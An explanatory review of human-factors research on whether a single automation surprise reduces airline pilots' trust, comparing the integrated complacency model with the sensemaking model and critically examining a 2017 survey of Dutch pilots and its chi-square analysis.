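# Does a single automation failure reduce operators' trust? Pilot surveys, experiments and calibrated reliance

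## Trust, reliance and surprise in an automated cockpit

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automatic system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it among pilots, drivers, ships' crews and industrial plant operators because people are more likely to use automation they trust. According to some theories, a single failure can lower trust sharply. But in a survey of Dutch airline pilots published in 2017, most of those who described a recent surprise from their cockpit automation said their trust had not changed. Whether the survey conflicts with these theories depends a good deal on how one defines failure and trust.

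### Autopilots, flight management systems and modes

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls for the pilot. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that the autopilot works out which control movements the chosen flight path requires, and then electric actuators called servos carry them out. The autopilot needs a target, which the pilot can set by hand, for instance by turning a knob to a heading of 270 degrees (due west). The target can also come from the flight management system (FMS), a computer that holds the flight plan as a list of waypoints, which are named positions along the route.

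A flight mode determines which target the autopilot follows. In heading mode, the autopilot holds the heading set on the knob, regardless of the route programmed in the flight management system (FMS). The FAA warns that it will do so until the fuel runs out. In lateral navigation mode (LNAV), the FMS sets the headings so that the aircraft follows the programmed route. Vertical navigation mode (VNAV) does the same for altitude and speed.

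*Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) describes cockpit automation as layers added over the years. The bottom layer keeps the aircraft stable and controls the engines. Above it, the autopilot and autothrottle fly to targets, which the flight management system at the top selects. Crews can turn lateral navigation (LNAV), vertical navigation (VNAV), the autopilot and the autothrottle each on or off, which gives sixteen combinations, and no single display shows which one is active. A strip of abbreviations above the artificial horizon lists the current modes, but Sherry and Donnelly find some of its labels ambiguous. A pilot can therefore know the aircraft well and still lose track of what it will do next.

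### An aircraft that turns back

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), which reports the Dutch survey, quotes a pilot on one such moment. The crew programs a new approach into the FMS while already flying an approach, and the aircraft heads back towards the start of the approach.

An approach is a published series of waypoints leading down to a runway, starting at the initial approach fix. The FMS treats one waypoint at a time as active, and in LNAV the autopilot steers towards it. When the aircraft arrives, the FMS makes the next waypoint on the list active, a step the FAA calls waypoint sequencing. Suppose the aircraft is some way down the list when the crew enters a new approach. The FMS starts the new list from the top, so the active waypoint is again an initial approach fix, this time one behind the aircraft. Because LNAV is still on, the autopilot turns back towards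 it.

The same logic appears in the documentation for navigation units in smaller aircraft. According to a PilotWorkshop training sheet (2017), activating an approach makes the initial approach fix the active waypoint. Garmin's *After A Missed Approach, How Can the Same Approach Be Re-Selected?* (2026) tells pilots not to reactivate an approach they are still flying, because the system will direct them back to the waypoint where they joined it. Airliner equipment differs, but the Dutch pilot's account is consistent with this behavior. The pilot understood the event almost at once, saying "It is clear why it happens", but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

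When air traffic controllers change the runway late, the crew has to reprogram the approach. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA, collects incident reports from crews. Its review of such cases, *Air Carrier In-Close Approach Change (ICAC) Events* (2007), found 313 reports since 1996 in which a late change of arrival, approach or runway had led to an incident. In one, the first officer of a Boeing 737 bound for Las Vegas reset the computer for a different runway, ended up with overlapping route data, and flew past a turn while sorting it out. ASRS analysts judged the aircraft to be the main problem in 11 of the 313 cases and the crew's performance in 197. These figures suggest that a good deal can go wrong when crews work with a computer that is in working order, but they cannot give a rate for such incidents because they depend on what pilots choose to report.

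### Surprise is not the same as failure

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect. An automation failure occurs when automation does not do what it was designed to do, or could reasonably be expected to do. Either can happen without the other. The aircraft that turns back surprises its crew even though it has no fault. If a crew already know that their autothrottle is faulty, they are not surprised when it disconnects, but it has still failed.

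Everyday speech blurs this, and so do questionnaires. De Boer and Dekker point out that a pilot who reports a "system malfunction" may mean any of the following:

- The system is broken: a part or a program has stopped working correctly.
- The system works as built, but the design is poor, so that it does not do what the designer intended.
- The system does what the designer intended, and the crew expected something else because their mental model, their working picture of how the system behaves, contains an error.

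They argue that strict certification makes broken parts and bad designs rare in airliners, so most reported malfunctions are probably misunderstandings. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how regulators approve aircraft, and nobody inspected the aircraft in question.

A case from July 2025 shows how hard the sorting can be. A Boeing 787 was flying in LNAV at 3,000 feet, direct to a waypoint the controller had assigned. The crew had armed the approach mode, so the autopilot would switch to the localizer, a radio beam marking the line of the runway, as soon as it picked up the beam. The aircraft turned early, about three nautical miles before the waypoint, and by the captain's account towards high terrain. The controller also noticed and gave the crew a heading back. In a report that ASRS's *B787 Navigation Software Anomalies* (2025) passed on to Boeing and the US regulator, the captain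 says the software needs a drastic update.

Perhaps it does, but before the approach the crew had discussed a recent bulletin about false localizer captures, so the operator already knew of something similar. The early turn could have been caused by a faulty receiver, a design that accepts a stray signal it should reject, or a crew arming the mode sooner than the system's known limits allow. The captain should draw a different conclusion about the aircraft in each case. ASRS stated that it lacked the details to assess the report's accuracy or the seriousness of the problem.

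Specialists also disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform, and review three aviation events that a narrow definition handles badly. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, replies that the concept becomes harder to apply as the boundary of the system widens, and sees similar confusion over the word "trust". In the case of the aircraft that turns back, the FMS worked correctly if judged alone. But if the system includes the crew, the displays and a controller who changes runways late, an interface that lets the aircraft reverse course without prompting the crew looks more like a design failure.

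### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard way to clear up confusion about trust is to separate it from reliance, as Lee and See do in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that most later work starts from. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation, accepting its output, or leaving it unchecked.

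Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object that intentions and actions have many causes besides trust, and that anyone who includes them in the definition will confuse those causes with trust. They borrow a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the automation, and the intention leads to an action. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of setting up the automation and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect the intention. Lack of time or a mistake in configuring the system can then keep the operator from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller completely but not switch it on because there are only seconds left.

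Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with good calibration along the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the line, where trust exceeds capability, and distrust lies below it, where trust falls short. Resolution and specificity also matter for judging the response to a failure. Resolution is how finely trust separates one level of capability from another. Someone who trusts a system that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or mode (functional specificity) or follows changes in capability from moment to moment (temporal specificity).

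After the aircraft turned back, a well-calibrated pilot might trust the FMS as a whole as much as before but be more wary of entering a new approach while LNAV is on. "My trust did not change" would then be a true and sensible answer, even though the pilot had learned something.

The corresponding terms for behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. The plainer terms are over-reliance and under-reliance, but judging either also requires considering the stakes. The amount of checking that is ample for a cabin temperature controller may be far too little for an approach between mountains.

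A table of trust against capability shows where each kind of error tends to arise. Lee and See provide the examples in the two cells where trust does not match capability.

| | The automation can handle the task | The automation cannot handle the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust is high** | Reliance is justified | Over-reliance is likely: the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground |
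| **Trust is low** | Under-reliance is likely: some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit | Manual control or close checking is justified |

The table simplifies, because trust and capability both come in degrees, and capability changes with the weather, the mode and the state of maintenance. It still shows that a fall in trust is neither good nor bad in itself. A failure that exposes a real weakness should move an overtrusting operator down a row, but an operator who moves down after a harmless misunderstanding with a capable system becomes worse calibrated.

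### Ratings, behaviour and the question itself

Researchers can study how people respond to a failure by asking them to rate their trust, usually on a numbered scale, or by observing their behaviour. Behavioural measures include whether people keep the automation on, whether they follow its advice, and how often they look at the raw instruments behind it. Experiments on complacency, meaning less checking than a stated standard of good monitoring requires, depend on behavioural measures.

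*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* traces the use of attitude surveys to an assumption that attitudes and behaviour are highly correlated. Evidence for that correlation in cockpits is limited. De Boer and Dekker, drawing on earlier work by Parasuraman and colleagues, report that no strong link has yet emerged between high self-reported trust and poor monitoring. Some of the gap between attitudes and behaviour follows from the chain above, because a busy operator may keep using a system they have just rated lower. Some of it arises when the question is about "the automation" in general and the behaviour involves only one mode. Memory also contributes if the rating comes long after the event.

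The 787 captain wrote in the report that the matter needed the highest attention and that the premature turn had seriously endangered the flight. During the approach, the crew overrode the automation, steered back to the approach course, and switched the approach mode on again. The report alone suggests a collapse of trust, but the crew stopped relying on the automation only briefly. Both may be true, because the crew may have reasonably judged that the mode would work properly once the aircraft was in the right place.

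The question "does one failure reduce trust?" is too loose to answer without knowing whether the failure is the operator's first and how long afterwards trust is measured. A student who has used a simulated aid for ten minutes and an airline captain with thousands of hours bring very different experience to the same error, and Lee and See note that people who initially expect perfection may abandon an aid once they find it imperfect. Trust can also fall and then recover after a passing fault, so a rating taken a minute later may show a drop that would not appear in a questionnaire months afterwards.

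An operator may lose trust in one part of a system but not the rest. Lee and See report that in simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A pilot might likewise lose trust in one approach mode but not in the autopilot, and a single rating of trust in "the system" might not show the change.

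## What two theories say happens after a failure

Two models of how people work with automation give different accounts of what follows a surprise. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) try to explain, in terms of attention, why people stop checking a system that usually works. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) try to describe how pilots work out what is going on after the aircraft does something odd. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to decide between the two, partly on the grounds that the first predicts a loss of trust after a failure and the second does not, although neither model is that definite about trust.

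### The integrated model: how complacency grows and how a failure checks it

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Automation bias is the habit of taking an automated aid's output as a substitute for looking and thinking. It can produce an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, or a commission error, in which a person follows automated advice that is wrong. They attribute both complacency and automation bias largely to where people direct their attention, and their "integrated model" puts the two into one sequence.

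The sequence begins with complacency potential, a person's tendency to watch a particular system less closely than they should. It depends partly on the person's attitudes to technology and on how reliable the system seems. People with high complacency potential don't always behave complacently. In the experiments, people became complacent when they had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may still check the flight path often when the cockpit is quiet, but hardly look at it during a late runway change.

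The next step is attentional bias, in which the operator looks at the raw instruments less often, or looks without taking in what they show. Situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next, then gets worse. If the automation keeps working, the aircraft flies its route and lands, and the crew never find out that their understanding of it was out of date. An error follows only if the automation fails during this time.

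Two feedback loops lead back from the outcome to the start of the sequence. Every uneventful flight seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so complacency potential rises, a process likened to "learned carelessness". A failure that the operator notices lowers trust and complacency potential and prompts more checking. One failure probably has a stronger effect than one success, since Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures of a fault-diagnosis aid affected trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. But an airline pilot may go through the first loop hundreds of times between failures, so it is hard to say which loop has the larger effect over a career.

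Parasuraman and Manzey write of the second loop that single failures "may considerably reduce" trust. They cite two laboratory studies, Lee and Moray (1992) on a simulated pasteurisation plant and Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) on aids that make mistakes on easy tasks. "May" makes this a claim about what can happen. It would be wrong if trust never fell much after one failure, but it could still be right if many operators' trust barely changed. A prediction that every operator's trust will fall considerably would be much stronger, and it would be hard to reconcile with several experiments that Lee and See report, in which some people's trust changed substantially as automation became more or less capable while other people's changed relatively little.

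One experiment also raises a problem for the first step of the sequence. Lee and See report that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency towards complacency, then had them monitor automation of constant reliability. High scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular system. The result counts against using such a questionnaire to identify poor monitors. It is weaker evidence against the model, because complacency potential in the model concerns a particular system and changes with experience of it.

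The model compares operators' attention with an optimal standard, and De Boer and Dekker argue that words like "complacency" explain nothing and only blame the operator. They have a point about the standard. A crew cannot watch everything during a late runway change, and unless someone has said beforehand what they ought to check, calling them complacent may mean only that they missed something. The charge of blame is less convincing, because the review found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it. This makes it look more like an ordinary limit of attention than a personal failing.

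### The sensemaking model: how pilots look for an explanation

Rankin and colleagues describe what happens when a pilot has noticed something and does not know what it means. Their central term is the frame, the working explanation that connects what a pilot observes and creates expectations about what will happen next. They took the idea from the data/frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues and combined it with a control loop from Hollnagel and Woods, in which events shape a person's understanding, understanding guides action, and action produces new events. Their crew-aircraft model has one such loop for each pilot, and the loops connect through the aircraft and through what the pilots tell each other.

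A surprise occurs when an observation does not fit the frame. Reframing is the work of revising the explanation, and it can involve several activities:

- **Questioning:** the pilot notices the mismatch and doubts the current explanation.
- **Preserving:** the pilot keeps the explanation, either because the odd reading seems unimportant or because no cue stands out.
- **Elaborating:** the pilot adds something to the explanation so that the new observation fits.
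- **Comparing:** the crew test rival explanations against what they can see.
- **Switching:** the crew adopt a different explanation, sometimes within seconds.
- **Abandoning:** the crew stop looking for an explanation and put the aircraft into a state they understand, usually by flying it by hand.

Rankin and colleagues added rapid switching and abandoning, which were not in Klein's theory, because their interviews contained examples of both. In one case, a captain meant to disconnect the autothrottle during an approach but instead pressed the go-around button, which commands a climb away from the runway. The aircraft went to full power and gained 600 to 700 feet before he disconnected the automation.

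Reframing can also lead to a wrong explanation. One first officer saw a 600 kg difference between the fuel tanks and concluded that there was a leak. The captain agreed, and they followed the leak checklist and shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged valve between the tanks. They had stopped looking for another explanation because theirs fitted the evidence they were considering.

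The model rests on interviews with 20 volunteer pilots from several western European airlines, who recalled 48 cases of surprise. Fourteen were instructors or examiners, and the group averaged nearly 11,000 flight hours. Rankin and colleagues sorted the difficulties into nine categories and published one case for each. They treat the cases as approximate accounts, useful for forming hypotheses, and drew no numbers from them. The interviews can therefore show that a response occurs, but not how common it is. Trust was not on the list of interview topics, so the pilots' comments about it were incidental.

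### Two crews who could not explain what they saw

One crew were descending early in the morning after a long flight when they heard a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed. They compared the indicators, found no difference, and assumed that the warning system had malfunctioned, which let them keep believing the flight was normal. Then they got a message that the wind shear warning had failed. The autothrottle added power in the middle of the descent, and the aircraft began to climb.

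The captain then disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle and flew by hand. The altitude on the instrument panel went blank. Pilots normally leave the cleared altitude to the system, so neither pilot could remember it and they had to ask the controller. The captain estimated that the confusion had lasted three or four minutes, and said this was partly because "you believe the system first". The crew never found an explanation that covered all the symptoms, and they felt lucky that the weather was good.

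The other crew had just taken off on a long night flight. The autopilot disengaged about five seconds after they engaged it. The checklist told them to trim the aircraft, so that it would hold its attitude without pressure on the controls, and then try again. The aircraft was already in trim, and the autopilot disengaged after every new attempt. The pilot monitoring the instruments then noticed that the indicator for the left landing gear was green and red at once, as if the gear were still moving. The crew levelled off at about 5,000 feet, checked the circuit breakers and called the technicians on the ground. They still didn't know what was wrong and faced hours of hand flying in the dark, so they went back.

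The pilot later learned that a faulty sensor had probably kept the aircraft's systems in ground mode, in which the autopilot will not stay on. If so, the autopilot had behaved as designed, given the sensor's signal. If asked during the climb, he might reasonably have said that he did not trust the autopilot, but a month later he might just as reasonably have said that he trusted it as before and doubted a sensor.

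Both crews stopped relying on automation that they could not explain. Rankin and colleagues report that several pilots similarly described accepting that they did not understand the situation but "knowing enough not to trust the automation". This is the closest the interviews come to a finding about trust, and it points to lowered trust. It is not a general rule, because several pilots also said that it is often better to let the automation handle a confusing situation, and one rule of thumb was to "sit on your hands" and think first. In a sudden mountain wave, for instance, the autopilot reduces the crew's workload, and taking over too quickly can make things worse.

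### The aircraft that turns back, in both models

The Dutch pilot's surprise, in which an aircraft heads back towards the start of its approach, can serve as a test case for both models. In the integrated model, the causes begin months earlier. On many flights, lateral navigation (LNAV) has followed the route, and crews who checked the active waypoint found nothing wrong, so they now check it less. Then a controller changes the runway during the approach. One pilot enters the new approach in the flight management system (FMS) while the other slows the aircraft and answers the radio. Neither checks which waypoint has become active. The aircraft banks away from the runway, and it is suddenly clear that the pilots' understanding of the flight is wrong.

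Whether the crew's trust now falls depends on how they interpret the turn. The FMS worked as designed. If the crew recognise this, they have had a surprise without a failure, and the second loop gives no clear reason for them to trust the FMS less. If they blame a faulty computer, they have had a failure as far as they know, so their trust may drop and they will probably check more next time. The integrated model does little to explain how a crew reach either conclusion.

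The sensemaking model covers this part. Before the turn, the crew's frame is that the aircraft is flying down to the new runway, so they expect its nose to stay pointed roughly that way. When it banks, they question the frame. One of them remembers that the FMS starts a new approach at its first waypoint, and they switch to a better explanation, that the FMS is working correctly but taking the aircraft to the wrong place. They select heading mode and turn back towards the runway. The Dutch pilot got this far in a fraction of a second. A crew who did not know the rule might wonder about a typing error or a bad position signal, run out of time, disconnect the autopilot and land by hand without finding out why the aircraft had turned.

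These crews could end up with different levels of trust after the same event. The crew who knew the rule may trust the FMS as before, or doubt it only when entering an approach with LNAV on. If they decide that the rule is a bad design, they may trust the FMS less *because* they understand it. The crew who never learned the rule have good reason to distrust the FMS more broadly. Lee and See's account of where trust comes from helps explain the difference. Trust can rest on the automation's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it), and it tends to be more stable when it rests on several of these rather than one. A turn in the wrong direction looks like bad performance to both crews, but the first crew still understand how the system works.

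Time pressure and stress make it more likely that the event stays unexplained. *Dealing with unexpected events on the flight deck* sets out a later model of startle and surprise, in which reframing is especially vulnerable to startle and acute stress. The same turn might therefore reduce trust more close to the ground than higher up, even if the automation behaved identically. This is an inference from the model, which nobody seems to have tested on trust.

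### Whether the models conflict

De Boer and Dekker draw three contrasting predictions from the models.

| | Integrated model | Sensemaking model |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust after one surprise** | May fall considerably | Does not necessarily fall, because the pilot reframes |
| **Who notices the surprise** | An alerting system or a colleague is instrumental | The pilot can notice unaided, at any time |
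| **Main cause of surprises** | Too much trust and too little situation awareness | Too little knowledge of the automation in the current situation |

The two entries on trust are compatible, because trust may fall under the integrated model and need not fall under sensemaking. They conflict only in the results section, where De Boer and Dekker drop the "may" and write that the integrated model predicted a considerable reduction after a single instance of contradictory feedback. The sensemaking prediction is also their own reading. They cite page 635 of the interview study, where Rankin and colleagues report pilots who knew enough not to trust the automation. The next page describes pilots who prefer to leave the automation on, which gives a little support to the weaker claim that trust need not fall. Neither page supports the idea that reframing protects trust in general.

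The prediction about noticing follows even less closely from the theories. An aircraft banking away from the runway is hard for either pilot to miss, however complacent, so the crew may not need outside help to spot the problem, even though people in the integrated model watch less as uneventful experience builds up. The sensemaking model also does not require pilots to notice problems alone. Most of the nine published cases involved a clear indication such as a warning light or sound, and in the go-around case the first officer told the captain which button he had pressed.

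The two models emphasize different causes. Parasuraman and Manzey look first at attention, while Rankin and colleagues look first at knowledge and circumstances. It is hard to predict from this difference what pilots will report. Pilots who had stopped monitoring closely would often not realize it, so the integrated model gives little reason to expect them to name their own complacency as the cause.

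In both models, reliable automation makes the next surprise harder to handle. In the integrated model, the cause is reduced attention. Rankin and colleagues suggest that pilots of very reliable aircraft meet too little variation to build up the frames that would help them spot trouble early. They also hold that expectations guide attention, which is close to the process Parasuraman and Manzey describe. One could reasonably use the integrated model to explain the months before a surprise and then use Rankin and colleagues' model for the minutes after it.

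A harder question for both theories is how far doubt spreads. If reframing confines it to one mode, the crew must be thinking of the automation as separate parts, and experimental results differ on how readily people do this. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review the evidence in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, distrust stayed with the faulty controller, but in later experiments with aircraft gauges and drones, one unreliable component also lowered trust in the reliable ones, though by less. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave some participants drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but doubt still spread between them.

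Muir and Moray (1996) reported an intermediate result, in which distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component but not to independent components. This pattern would fit a cockpit, where lateral and vertical navigation both depend on the flight management system. However, a 2021 replication with a simulated pasteuriser found inconsistent data patterns, and FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed.

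Lopez and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 82 students used a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms. All four lighting systems worked perfectly in the first half, but one fell to 60% reliability in the second. Among students who had a single voice assistant for every room, trust changed for all four systems. Among those who had four assistants with different names and voices, trust fell only for the faulty system. Both groups, however, reduced their use of only the faulty system.

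The experiment suggests that the spread of doubt depends partly on how a system is presented to its users. But dimming lights is very different from flying an approach, and a system that is wrong 40% of the time fails far more often than one that surprises a crew once. A pilot who thinks of the FMS, the autopilot and the autothrottle as a single "it", as in the common cockpit question "What is it doing now?", may find it harder to keep doubt about one from spreading to the others.

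## What Dutch airline pilots reported

The Dutch survey used that same cockpit question, "What is it doing now?", to jog pilots' memories. Its main results appeared in two articles. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) estimates how often surprises happen and how serious they are. *Models of Automation Surprise* covers trust, how pilots noticed the surprise, and what they thought had caused it. The finding that most pilots reported no change in trust holds up reasonably well. De Boer and Dekker conclude from it that the sensemaking model fits pilots better than the integrated model does, but this conclusion is much weaker.

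### The pilots and the questions

Two hundred pilots filled in the questionnaire, on paper or on a website, in Dutch or in English. The researchers reached them through a mailing by the Dutch Airline Pilots Association, through pilots' websites and at pre-flight briefings. Most worked for KLM, according to Hurts and De Boer (2016), who re-analysed the same answers in *Automation surprise looked at from a Demands-Resources Perspective*. Of the pilots, 54% were captains and 42% were first officers. Their median age was 38, and their median flying experience was 7,500 hours, with a range of 750 to 27,500. Some made three flights a month and others 43, so the group probably included both long-haul and short-haul crews.

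De Boer and Dekker consider the group representative of Dutch airline pilots. It may well be in age, rank and aircraft type, but the pilots chose whether to take part, and De Boer and Dekker give no response rate. In *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'* (2013), a notice that seems to come from the same project, a member of the pilots' forum PPRuNe called Fly-Over invited anyone with commercial flying experience to answer 20 questions for the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. Fly-Over named automation surprise as the subject and listed things that pilots tend to exclaim during one. Pilots with a memorable surprise to report were presumably keener to respond, which matters most for the estimate of how often surprises happen. It could also affect the trust results, but the direction is hard to guess, since pilots who are annoyed with their automation and pilots who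 enjoy explaining it both have a reason to answer.

In the questionnaire, pilots were asked to describe the last time the automation had made them wonder aloud what it was doing or why it was in a particular mode. This is looser than the formal definition that Hurts and De Boer quote from Dekker's earlier work, which requires the automation to act against the crew's expectations without any related crew input just before. The aircraft that turned back towards the start of its approach arguably doesn't meet that definition, because the crew had just entered the approach that made it turn. The looser wording usefully covers whatever pilots themselves experience as a surprise, but it also means that many of the events may have involved no failure.

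The trust question began with the statement "Automation surprises can cause the automation to be perceived as less trustworthy." Pilots then reported whether their last surprise had changed their trust in the system, on a scale from 1 (trust did not change) to 6 (much less trust).

### The answers on trust

Of the 200 pilots, 186 had experienced at least one surprise, and 180 appear in the trust results.

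| Answer | Pilots | Share of the 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 106 | 59% |
| 2 or 3 | 57 | 32% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 17 | 9% |

If the 180 pilots were a random sample of those with a surprise to describe, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 66% for the 59%, and about 6% to 15% for the 9% who chose 4 or higher. These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for who volunteered or how the question was worded.

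Most pilots reported no loss of trust after the surprise, while 74 pilots (41%) reported some. De Boer and Dekker emphasize the first result and point out that only a small minority reported a strong reduction, which is a fair description. Nine in ten pilots rated their loss of trust in the lower half of the scale. These figures fit poorly with the theory that one surprise usually destroys a pilot's trust, and also with the theory that trust never falls after a surprise.

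### The case for the sensemaking model

De Boer and Dekker had used the two models to make predictions about trust, who notices a surprise and what causes it. They compared the pilots' answers with these predictions and judged the sensemaking model the better fit on all three points.

They care whether complacency or system complexity causes most surprises because the answer affects what airlines and manufacturers should do. If complacency is the main cause, the obvious remedy is to train pilots to monitor better. If complexity is, it makes more sense to change the displays and the logic of the automation, and to help pilots understand how it works. Dekker (2019) made the same case again in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, a talk about an accident. He attributed the accident partly to culture, faulty mental models and old systems, and said that no training or written guidance would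 have protected the crew.

The researchers wrote the questionnaire to learn how common surprises are in routine flying, how serious they are, and what makes them more likely, not to settle this question. Hurts and De Boer had already presented results in 2014, two years before Rankin and colleagues published their interview study. De Boer and Dekker therefore had to pick out questions that seemed relevant to the two models after the pilots had answered them. Reusing a survey this way is fine, but nobody had said in advance how large a loss of trust would count for or against either model, so it is unclear whether 59% is a lot or a little.

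### What the chi-square test rules out

De Boer and Dekker support their reading with a chi-square test, which here compares the number of pilots who gave each answer with the number expected if all six answers were equally popular. With 180 pilots, that is 30 per answer. The test squares the difference between each actual number and 30, divides it by 30, and adds up the six results. The 106 pilots who reported no change contribute (106 − 30)² / 30, or about 193, to a total of 252. If the six answers were equally popular, a total above about 20 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

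The test showed that the six answers were not equally popular, but neither model had predicted that they would be. It cannot favour either model, because it would give the same result whether trust held steady or fell sharply. If 106 pilots had reported much less trust and only a handful had reported no change, the differences from 30 would have been the same sizes and the total would still have been 252.

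In the March 2017 preprint of *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker used the test only to say that the distribution was "not random", and argued for the sensemaking model separately. By September they were calling the distribution itself "a statistically significant finding in support of the contextual control loop", their name for the sensemaking model.

The statistic is useful only for narrowing down how the other 74 pilots answered. Since 106 pilots chose 1, 57 chose 2 or 3, and 17 chose 4 or higher, the statistic rounds to 252 only if between 26 and 31 pilots chose 2, about as many chose 3, and between three and nine chose each of 4, 5 and 6. The average score was therefore between 1.8 and 1.9, and at most nine pilots in the survey said that they had much less trust in the system.

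Testing whether most pilots' trust stays the same would have been more informative. The confidence interval starts at 52%, so the survey suggests, by a small margin, that more than half of pilots like these would report no change. That is useful to know about pilots, but it does little to distinguish between the two models, because neither predicts what share of operators should lose trust.

### Who noticed the surprise

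Of the 176 pilots who answered the question about how the surprise was discovered, 89% said they had noticed it themselves. Another 7% credited an alerting system, 5% credited the other pilot, and none credited air traffic control. De Boer and Dekker take this as support for the sensemaking model, in which a pilot can notice a mismatch without outside help.

The wording of the question probably produced much of this result. Pilots were asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which people usually say when they see the strange behaviour themselves. A pilot whose colleague calmly mentions that the aircraft has left its altitude may never say it. The answers also could not include events that nobody noticed, which are the ones that most worry people who study complacency.

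Another reason to doubt that the 89% describes surprises in general is that airliners have two pilots. Whenever one notices a surprise first and points it out, the other experiences it as a surprise pointed out by a colleague. If all pilots reported all their surprises, "I noticed it first" and "my colleague told me" should be about equally common. The figures could still be right for surprises in general if both pilots usually notice at the same moment, as they might when an aircraft banks the wrong way. Otherwise, pilots must have tended to remember or choose the surprises they had spotted themselves.

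De Boer and Dekker mention a similar explanation: people may remember positive events better, and a surprise may hurt pilots' self-esteem, which recovers if they believe they dealt with it. They call this explanation "slightly far-fetched", but it seems fairly plausible given that respondents credited the other pilot in only one case in twenty.

### What "no change" could mean

The wording of the trust question made the result that De Boer and Dekker emphasize less likely. Pilots had just read that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy, and five of the six answers were degrees of lost trust. Some pilots who had hardly thought about it may have picked a 2 because the question led them to expect a loss, so the true share with no loss could be higher than 59%.

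The scale also had no answer for pilots whose trust had risen. A pilot who works out why the aircraft turned back can predict when it will happen again, and may feel more comfortable with the flight management system (FMS) than before. Hurts and De Boer suggest that pilots need to test their trust in automation now and then to build and maintain it, and that a surprise can prompt such a test. The pilot looks for the cause and then decides whether to use more automation or less. On this account some surprises should leave trust higher, but those pilots could only have answered 1, along with everyone whose trust had stayed the same. Hurts and De Boer did not test whether surprises can raise trust. They predicted that surprises would be more frequent when the level of automation did not match how long the pilot had been on duty, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

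A report of no change also doesn't show how much the pilot trusted the system beforehand. A pilot who had distrusted the vertical navigation mode for ten years could truthfully answer 1 after another surprise, and so could one who trusted it completely and regarded the surprise as a fluke. These two pilots should behave very differently on the next approach. Pilots could also have interpreted "system" differently, with one thinking of a single mode and another of the whole aircraft.

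The question also gave no time frame for the change in trust. The median pilot's last surprise was 20 flights earlier, or about three weeks at the median of 28 flights a month. That is recent enough to remember, but long enough for trust to have dropped that day and recovered over the normal flights that followed. A pilot whose trust had recovered could report a change because it had dropped, or no change because it was back to its earlier level.

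Hindsight may have made losses of trust harder to remember. People find it hard to recall how doubtful they felt before they knew the explanation for an event, and the pilot whose aircraft turned back already had the explanation when answering the survey. The first person to reply to Fly-Over on the forum asked whether hindsight would bias pilots' recollections.

De Boer and Dekker accept much of this. They write that self-reports and trust ratings given after the event may limit how valid and reliable the data are, and that using volunteers may have biased the results, especially the estimate of how common surprises are. They defend the ratings by saying that earlier studies mostly measured trust that way, so the comparison is fair to the integrated model. That is reasonable for trust. But the model also predicts that operators check more after a failure, and the survey didn't measure what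 pilots did, so a pilot who answered 1 may still have checked the active waypoint on every approach since.

### Dozens of earlier surprises

De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has about three surprises a year. For a pilot who makes 28 flights a month, that is about one every 112 flights. They found surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex flight modes, and in duty periods of more than eight hours.

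The re-analysis gives higher rates. Hurts and De Boer calculated each pilot's rate of surprises per flight as 1 / (2 × (N − 0.5)), where N is the number of flights since the last surprise. They included the 2 because they assumed that the questionnaire reaches pilots, on average, halfway between one surprise and the next. For the median pilot, this gives about one surprise in 39 flights. Allowing for how often each pilot flew, they found a median of 0.40 surprises a month, or nearly five a year, and a mean of 1.44 a month, or about 17 a year.

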